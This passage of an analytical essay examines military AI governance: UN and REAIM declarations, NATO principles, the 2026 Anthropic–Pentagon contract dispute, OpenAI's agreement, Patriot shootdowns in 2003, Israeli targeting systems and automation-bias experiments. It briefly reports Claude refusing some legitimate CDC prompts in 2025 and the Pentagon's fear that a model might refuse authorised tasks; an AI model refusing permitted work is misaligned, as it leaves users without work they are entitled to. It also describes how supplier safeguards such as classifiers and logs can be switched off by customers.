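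There are two plausible reasons for the smaller number. According to The Sun Malaysia, Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR confirmed that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, put more weight on politics, arguing that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington found it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. The text became more concrete at about the same time as the United States stepped back, so the numbers are consistent with either explanation.

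### The General Assembly and NATO

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI reach many more states than the summits do. A committee of the Assembly approved the first in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, including miscalculation and arms races.

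In 2025 the United States changed its vote from yes to no. It objected that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. That was a large claim, since the resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting. The full Assembly still adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. A third resolution passed that autumn, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI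 in military for third year* (2026). A government's vote for one of these resolutions shows rivals that it wants to keep discussing military AI, but reveals very little about how its army will use it.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system. The alliance has only 32 members, but they plan and fight together, so each has a practical reason to care whether another's software works. NATO adopted explainability, traceability and reliability five years before negotiators in Geneva cut those words from the text on autonomous weapons.

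### Evidence that the texts change anything

Much of the declaration spread American practice to other governments, so the United States had very little to change. The clearest evidence is in the wording. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on unintended bias to one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles and note that it closely resembles NATO's. They also cite the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight that the declaration recommends.

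In 2019 the Geneva expert group agreed on a non-binding principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principle, which did not originate at the Pentagon, also appears in the A Coruña text and in the draft that the Geneva group adopted in 2026. That draft could still become a treaty.

Evidence that the declarations have changed how armies buy or use AI is much weaker, and the claim remains unproven. Just Security, RSIS, and Horowitz and Kahn all assessed the REAIM process around the time of the third summit, and none of them names a national policy or procurement rule that a government adopted because of these texts. Horowitz and Kahn describe national policies as a haphazard patchwork, where they exist at all. These assessments may have missed examples, since they are short commentaries and rules on military purchasing seldom make the news.

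Exchanges of practice are easier to document. Five regional consultations on responsible military AI took place in 2025, in addition to the American working groups and the June meeting in Geneva. Afina (2026) attended all five and drew on them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. Such meetings could matter a good deal to a small defence ministry that has never tested a classifier, but attendance figures can't show whether it went on to test one.

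Even a count of national policies could mislead. Suppose that 20 of the declaration's 54 endorsers published a testing policy within three years, but only 10 of about 140 other countries did. The rates would be:

20 ÷ 54 ≈ 37%

10 ÷ 140 ≈ 7%

This apparently large effect may not be due to the declaration, because governments that already plan to test their systems are the ones most likely to sign a text about testing. If 16 of the 20 had already been drafting their policies when they endorsed the declaration, it could have prompted at most four, or about 7% of endorsers, the same rate as everywhere else. It would be better to examine states that had no such plans when they signed, and check whether their officials cited the declaration when they wrote the rules.

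### Do declarations get in the way of a treaty?

Critics say that vague texts let governments claim restraint without changing anything. Sweijs and Romansky report that the main criticism of both the American declaration and the first REAIM text was that neither defined "responsible" AI. A government could endorse either one and still buy the tank-hunting munition it had already planned to buy, with the same software and tests. If outsiders cannot see the tests, they cannot accuse the government of breaking its commitment.

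Critics also worry that declarations take time and political attention away from a treaty. Some of the officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed have a similar worry. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that these officials think a modest agreement now could prevent a stronger one later.

The events of 2026 give this second criticism only limited support. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) lists seven sponsors of the treaty proposal. Four of them, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, had also endorsed the A Coruña text, so endorsing a declaration did not stop them from seeking a treaty. The United States opposed a treaty and did not endorse the declaration either, so it is hard to argue that the softer text gave it an excuse.

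Diplomats have limited time, so negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave less of it for discussing military AI more broadly. According to Just Security, if states moved the autonomous weapons talks to the General Assembly, they would be unlikely to agree to a second formal process there on military AI in general. Decision-support software might then get less attention.

The best argument for political declarations is their broader coverage. The American declaration and the A Coruña text both cover decision-support software, which the Geneva text leaves out. An army could obey a strict treaty on autonomous weapons and still have officers approving a hundred targets an hour recommended by software.

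Defenders also point to speed. The United States announced 32 endorsers about nine months after unveiling its declaration, whereas talks on autonomous weapons, which experts began in Geneva in 2014, have still not produced a treaty. The comparison somewhat overstates the declaration's achievement, because governments agree faster when they give up so little.

Their third argument is that declarations attract states that refuse a treaty. Türkiye, for example, told the Geneva group that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, yet it endorsed the A Coruña text. The United States and China were better examples in 2023, when both supported the Call to Action. By 2026 neither would endorse the new text, and Russia, India and Israel did not endorse it either. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle powers should carry on anyway, since those countries created the summits and can still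 help each other use AI safely. That would help their commanders, but it would do little for a government worried mainly about what Russia or China will do.

Blanchard thinks the "ban or bust" argument hides most of the real options. States differ over how restrictive a rule should be, whether it should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to seek one large agreement or several small ones. Some officials value a declaration or shared guidance as a step towards law. Discussing these views openly might reveal more agreement than states realise, though Blanchard admits it might also reveal more disagreement.

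He is right that governments need not choose between a treaty and a declaration. They could pursue a treaty on weapons that select their own targets and use declarations for the software that advises people, and Blanchard and Goussac urge them to consider the risks that the weapons and the software share. But not every option necessarily does good. A declaration that asks for "appropriate" safeguards gives an outsider almost nothing to check. The A Coruña text at least makes a few requests whose results could be visible, such as naming an official responsible for military AI and sharing the procedure for legal reviews. A foreign ministry could find out whether any of the 45 endorsers had done either without needing to see any code.

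## Company policies and contract terms

Armed forces now get much of their most capable AI from a few private companies, which have their own rules about military use. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested how well such rules hold when the customer objects.

### How a supplier can restrict use

The simplest restriction is a *usage policy*, a published list of things customers may not do, which the company writes and can change on its own. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy. After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone-video project, Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, but it deleted that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. The new principles call for appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, and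 Google could supply a weapons program without violating them.

A *contract clause* is firmer than a company policy because both sides have to agree to change it. If the customer breaks the clause, the supplier can sue or end the contract, but only once it has found out about the breach.

*Technical safeguards* can include training a model to refuse certain requests and using separate programs, called classifiers, to scan what users type and block some of it. *Logs* of users' requests let somebody spot misuse later. The supplier may also have a right to *withdraw* the service.

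How well these restrictions work depends on who runs the model.

| Restriction | The supplier runs the model | The customer runs it on a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or clause | Binding, and the supplier may notice a breach | Binding, but the supplier relies on the customer's honesty |
| Trained refusals | Work, and the supplier can revise them | Work as delivered, until someone retrains or replaces the model |
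| Classifiers | The supplier can block requests and update the filters | Work only if the customer leaves them on |
| Logs | The supplier can read them | Only the customer can read them |
| Withdrawal | Can take effect at once | The supplier can refuse new versions, but the old one keeps running |

The fullest account of Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits over their dispute. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a deployed model. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The court therefore described Anthropic's usage policy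 as a purely contractual limit.

A supplier has even less control over a model that anyone can download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's freely available model, for military intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

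American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

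In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services.

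Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December until March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits.

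Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that current frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and he objected to domestic mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He supported partially autonomous weapons, accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

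On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and covered only supplies for the department's national security systems. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract wording and written, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the department told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

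### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and by the time she ruled, the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

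The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

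Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they were irrelevant under the statute.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, and a law about sabotage can require a hostile motive even if another procurement law doesn't. The rulings do differ on retaliation, which Lin found but the Washington majority rejected, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

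Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

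Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published parts of it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The models "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

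The second half of that clause greatly weakens the first, because it means the clause requires human control over a weapon only where law or policy already does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Anthropic's restriction would have applied regardless of the department's policy.

OpenAI also says that its contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when they signed, even if the government later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded that this appears to be wrong. The published wording supports them, because it cites the 2023 directive by date only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to what policy "requires", which most naturally means whatever policy is in force at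 the time. The question became practical in June, when the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

The agreement is firmer on surveillance. Since an amendment on 2 March, it prohibits the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban specifically covers the use of personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI announced no similar change to the clause on weapons.

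OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that the company controls and can update, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. This puts OpenAI in the left-hand column of the table even though the work is classified. Anthropic, by contrast, could only trust the customer to follow the policy.

OpenAI argues that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. That need is probably real for a munition that must work when the enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a distant data centre could pick targets for a drone that stays connected. It could also draw up a target list for an officer to approve in seconds, which the clause on autonomous weapons may not cover. Classifiers might catch either use, though a request to find trucks in a video may look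 the same whether an analyst or a weapon receives the answer.

Less is known about other suppliers. Neither Google nor xAI, which makes the model Grok, is known to have published its own clause on human control. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many vendors that had never raised such concerns, and his January order applies to all of them. OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company.

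### Who should set the limits

The government holds that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's board. Commanders also can't rely on software in a plan if they don't know whether it will refuse a task. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

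Some evidence in the record supports this concern. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the proposal was a poor one, because nobody should have to call a supplier during a missile attack. Amodei (2026) denied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had ever wanted a role in operational decisions.

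In 2025 the commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can surprise users, but a contract clause cannot make a model refuse anything. The department already tests each version before accepting it, which could reduce the risk of such surprises.

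The argument about elected officials would be more persuasive if they had written the limits. Congress has not yet passed its proposed rules on human control of weapons, and the Pentagon can change its own directive. A clause that allows all lawful uses therefore lets the Pentagon loosen the contract's limits by changing its own policy.

A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose does not decide what the military may do. The Pentagon could buy from another company, and it signed with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic.

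Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less about weapons than about who should write the rule. In February the Pentagon's spokesman said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But two months later the department said in its revised targeting doctrine that completely autonomous systems might be needed, so Anthropic had some reason to want the limit in writing.

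The companies' first argument is that current models are not reliable enough. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer may not have, and Amodei's emails to Michael relied on the company's knowledge of Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes". The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Amodei's public statement gives no error rate for choosing targets and no comparison with soldiers or existing weapons.

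At a hearing in May, two judges suggested that the model's unpredictability, along with the government's distrust of the vendor, could help to justify designating Anthropic a supply risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unpredictability is a reasonable ground for keeping a model out of a weapon, but a weaker one for excluding a particular company, because Lin found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

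The reliability argument will also stop applying if the models improve enough. Amodei's wording allows for this, since he objects to what "today's" systems can do. A supplier that still refused would then need a moral reason or have to rely on the companies' second argument, that suppliers may decline uses they dislike.

Suppliers often decline business, and their right to do so seems sound while the customer has alternatives. It would be harder to defend if only one company could make, say, software that prevented false warnings of a nuclear attack. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel a supplier in some emergencies. But as Amodei pointed out, threatening both to compel Anthropic and to exclude it was contradictory, because the first threat implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was a danger.

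After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on one limit may lose all its Pentagon work, including uses that nobody disputes. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, the signatories called it a "category error" to use a tool meant for foreign adversaries against an American company. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill pending in Congress in July would narrow that tool by barring the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

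### What a clause can secure

A contract clause tied to technical limits can control a single system more closely than most of the norms that governments have agreed on. For example, a contract might specify that a model may run only in a named data centre, that an officer must enter any output by hand before it reaches a weapon, and that the supplier may inspect the logs. A commander would then know exactly which tasks the system cannot do without her staff, whereas a promise of "appropriate" human judgement would leave this much less clear.

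But such a clause binds only one supplier, and the government needs only one that will accept its terms. Suppose four companies make models good enough for a task, and each has an 80% chance of refusing to supply it without a limit. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The government therefore has about a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier, even though each company will probably refuse. If punishing one company cut the chance of refusal to 50% for each of the other three, the chance of all four refusing would fall to 0.8 × 0.5³, or about 10%. Companies could raise that chance by agreeing on a common limit, though competition law might stop them.

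Rival states learn little from these terms, because OpenAI published only extracts and the parties can amend the rest without telling anyone. A Chinese analyst could tell from the dispute that the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's ban on autonomous warfare, but not whether it was considering autonomous weapons or would have rejected any limit written by a supplier.

### Requirements written by the buyer

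Limits last longer when the state writes them into its own purchasing rules, which can also bind many companies at once. Hegseth's January order applied to every company that wanted to sell AI services to the department, whereas Anthropic's policy covered only Anthropic. Hegseth used the order to remove suppliers' limits, but a government could use the same method to require human control.

For a munition that hunts tanks, the buyer might require the supplier to:

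- disclose every known cause of mistakes, along with the test results
- deliver fixed software, and give notice before replacing it so that the army can test the new version
- include a control that lets an operator call off an attack
- record the data behind each choice of target, in a form the army's investigators can read.

The second requirement matters particularly for language models. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one, and the old model's good test results may not hold for the new one.

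All bidders would face the same conditions, so none could win the contract by offering weaker ones. The conditions would also still apply if the supplier changed. Tender documents are often public, so a rival could at least read what the army had asked for. If the government put the conditions into its general procurement regulations, it would usually have to publish any significant change and invite comments.

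Buyers can waive the conditions they set, and a new minister can replace those conditions. They also don't help when the buyer wants fewer limits. In that case a supplier's refusal may be the only check, and it can at least force the government to explain publicly why it wants the limit removed.

A small defence ministry may want strict conditions but lack the bargaining power to get them. A company selling thousands of munitions to a large army has little reason to open its test records for an order of 50. Several small buyers could order together on the same terms, or ask for the records the large army has already obtained.

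## Unwritten standards set by military practice

Armed forces set standards through habit as well as through written contracts and purchasing rules: how long an operator gets to decide, what appears on the screen, and what officers come to regard as normal. Ingvild Bode, who studies war at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that such habits have already set a low standard for how much human control counts as enough.

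### How repeated use becomes a standard

*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes legal norms from social norms. Bode counts voluntary declarations as legal norms. Social norms are shared ideas of appropriate conduct that people seldom write down or discuss.

A social norm about human control can develop gradually. Engineers automate a task because people are too slow at it, which leaves the operator with slightly less to do. Few people object, since someone still sits at the console, and the next design starts from the new arrangement. Other states buy or copy the weapon. Decades later, officers may treat having a few seconds to veto an attack as ordinary human control, although no government proposed that standard. Bode stresses that nobody intended this outcome.

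Such a norm is not customary international law, which requires consistent, widespread practice and a belief among states that the law obliges them to follow it. The norm could still weaken a treaty. If negotiators agreed on "human judgement and control", each army could cite its existing consoles as evidence that it complies. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) warned that existing practice could undercut the Geneva talks unless diplomats examined it openly.

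Outsiders often struggle to find out what military practice is. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had in 2020 used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions. But Bode notes that STM had previously advertised the munition as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Both descriptions could be true of the same munition, and neither establishes how it was used in Libya.

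### The operator's task in automatic mode

Air defence provides the best evidence for Bode's argument because it has the longest history. Designers began automating it in the 1960s, when they feared crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. About 89 states now operate air defence systems. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 types of system and concluded that operators had gone from controlling the weapons to supervising them.

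The radar of the American Patriot air defence system tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them and displays them to the crew as symbols. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He reports that a contractor's engineer told him the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly jets also fly and mistaken identifications are far more likely. Yet its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

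The operators mostly watch. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During that minute, operators must work out what is happening and spot a mistake in a task they rarely perform themselves.

American law appears to demand more than this. According to Bode and Watts, a 1987 statute allows missile defences such as Patriot to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision", a phrase that nobody has defined. The unwritten standard was lower than the statute's. Hawley found that the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used these systems, and that officials would say they had met it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

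### Two aircraft lost in 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the shootdown to a combination of failures.

The software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq had. The jet's identification equipment had probably lost power, so it did not respond to the battery's signal. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early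 and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

A person did approve that shot. The second loss, on 2 April, happened after commanders had tried to add another human check. According to Hawley, they left the software in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

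In Kuwait, the crew decided to fire without the information they needed to decide well. The officer on 2 April did not realise that he was deciding to fire. The check that commanders had added to prevent another accident failed because he either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

The figures from that war help to explain why crews trusted the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot made 11 engagements in all, including the two mistakes:

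2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005% of friendly flights

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18% of engagements

When the system recommended firing, the target was friendly almost one time in five. A crew could still conclude that the system was almost never wrong, because they could watch thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely.

In response to these losses, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, and the Army began to teach crews how to question the software's classifications. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control. These responses are evidence against the idea that armed forces consider any human role, however small, appropriate.

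The changes were limited, though. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers left these jobs before becoming proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also exempts many supervised defensive weapons from senior review, which suggests that officials see this kind of supervision as routine. Bode's account therefore seems broadly right for air defence, although armies tolerate some arrangements because they have nothing better, which does not mean they approve of them.

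### From data to an approved target

With decision-support software, a person always makes the final choice, but the software may influence several earlier ones. Because the final choice is human, the software seems to avoid the problem, and an army that uses it can readily claim to meet the A Coruña declaration, which calls for such software to support human judgement and not replace it.

| Step | What the software may do | What people decide | How judgement can drop out |
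|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Combine phone records, images and sensor readings | Which sources to use | Nobody asks what the data leave out |
| Define a target | Learn a pattern from examples | Who or what counts as an enemy | The examples include people who are not fighters |
| Score and flag | Rank people, vehicles or buildings | How high a score must be | Commanders lower the threshold to get more targets |
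| Check | Display supporting evidence | Whether other evidence agrees | The analyst consults only data the software has already used |
| Assess harm | Estimate who else is present | Whether the harm would be excessive | An old estimate replaces a fresh look |
| Approve | Present a list | Whether to attack | The commander assumes that others did the checks |

This process can run without anyone exercising judgement, even if somebody is responsible for every step. An analyst may pass on a doubtful name because a lawyer will review it, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has verified it. The commander then approves the name because the other two did, and none of the three has examined the evidence.

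Checking can also be circular. If the software flagged a man because of his phone records, an analyst adds little by confirming the choice with the same records. Stanislav Petrov could check his satellites against ground radars because the two systems failed for different reasons. An analyst likewise needs evidence that is independent of the software's.

### What is known about Gaza and Iran

In November 2023 the Israeli armed forces said that Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites to attack, used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. They said the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A complete match could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

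Most of the claims about Lavender come from the press. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that the main check was whether the target was a man. According to the officers, the army had examined a sample and found the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

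The Israeli armed forces denied much of this. They said they did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. They said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both sides accept that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about what those people did before approving them. Outsiders cannot settle this without the records. Bode relies on press reports of this kind and treats the few well-known cases as representative of how armies use decision-support systems. This generalization goes a little too far, because journalists are more likely to hear about systems that trouble the people who use them.

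The US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to Fox News. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says reports have linked American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians, and cites a 5 March Bloomberg article about using AI to speed up operations. Such a link does not show that software chose a particular target or that an officer approved it carelessly.

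The nearest thing to an official denial is the Pentagon's general assurance in April that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how much the officers in the loop contributed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations the officers received, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected.

### Experiments on automation bias

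Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries and registered their predictions in advance.

Participants had to identify aircraft. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task, whether advice came from a person or an AI, and whether they described the adviser as highly competent. They also measured how much each participant knew about AI.

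Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described also made a difference.

The result may suggest that a short course on AI could do harm by replacing an officer's healthy suspicion with unjustified confidence. But it does not prove that more teaching would make anyone less biased, because the researchers did not assign knowledge at random and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

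A smaller study tested decisions about killing more directly. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked participants in a simulated drone mission to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in images. Each participant made a choice, then heard a robot's opinion, not knowing that it was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

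Automation bias may persist with experience, although Horowitz (2026) expects it to become less likely as people learn more about AI. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier research and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Hawley's account of Patriot suggests one reason is that long periods without a mistake make crews less vigilant. Knowing how AI works in general may therefore be less useful than having seen a particular system fail.

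None of these studies tested serving officers with the language models that armed forces now use. A current model can explain its recommendation fluently. That might help an officer spot a bad recommendation, or it might make the recommendation more persuasive.

### Time, workload, training and screens

The research has implications for how armies organise the work, starting with how much time officers have to check each target. In an invented example, software recommends 100 targets a day and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target catches one of the 10 mistakes, while one who spends ten minutes on each catches six. The longer checks would take nearly 17 hours a day, compared with about half an hour for the shorter ones.

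| Time per target | Total time for 100 targets | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 33 minutes | 9 |
| 10 minutes | About 17 hours | 4 |

An army that wants the slower check needs at least two officers on full shifts, or fewer recommendations. If it buys software that doubles the recommendations but keeps the same staff, it halves the time available for each one. Other duties reduce that time further. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation worst when several tasks compete for their attention.

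Training should include cases in which the software is wrong. Hawley wants operators to practise on difficult examples until they learn when to trust the system and when to double-check it. He criticises the Army's earlier training for rewarding crews that performed drills correctly, which a crew can do without understanding what the system is doing.

The interface could also help by showing the raw image beside the recommendation, with any evidence against it and the date of each source. It could require the officer to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook's participants made their own choice first and still deferred to the machine, so this measure would not eliminate the bias, but it would at least show how often officers change their minds.

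These decisions have to come early. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode points out that designers often determine whether users can understand and question a system's output, and that armies can make only limited changes once it is in service.

### When approval is control

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of a particular attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice. The operator must also be able to stop the attack. In practice, approving an attack amounts to control only if the person has the time, information and competence to judge it and a real possibility of refusing.

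The people who fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, which might have been enough if they had been able to see the wider airspace. They were fully trained, but not for false alarms. They were free to hold fire, but they believed a missile was coming straight at them. It would be unfair to say they approved the attack automatically, but their approval does not prove that humans were in control.

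Being able to refuse is the easiest condition to overlook. It depends partly on what happens if the officer does nothing. If an attack goes ahead unless she objects within ten seconds, her distraction counts as approval, whereas if the attack needs her authorisation, her distraction only delays it. Refusal also has to be acceptable to her superiors. An officer who expects a reprimand for missing a daily quota of targets has good reason not to refuse, even if she can in theory.

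*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports on a project that consulted 47 specialists, including soldiers, lawyers and engineers. It recommends that AI not reduce human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". It defines human agency as the power to act, combined with the ability to foresee a system's effects and time to deliberate.

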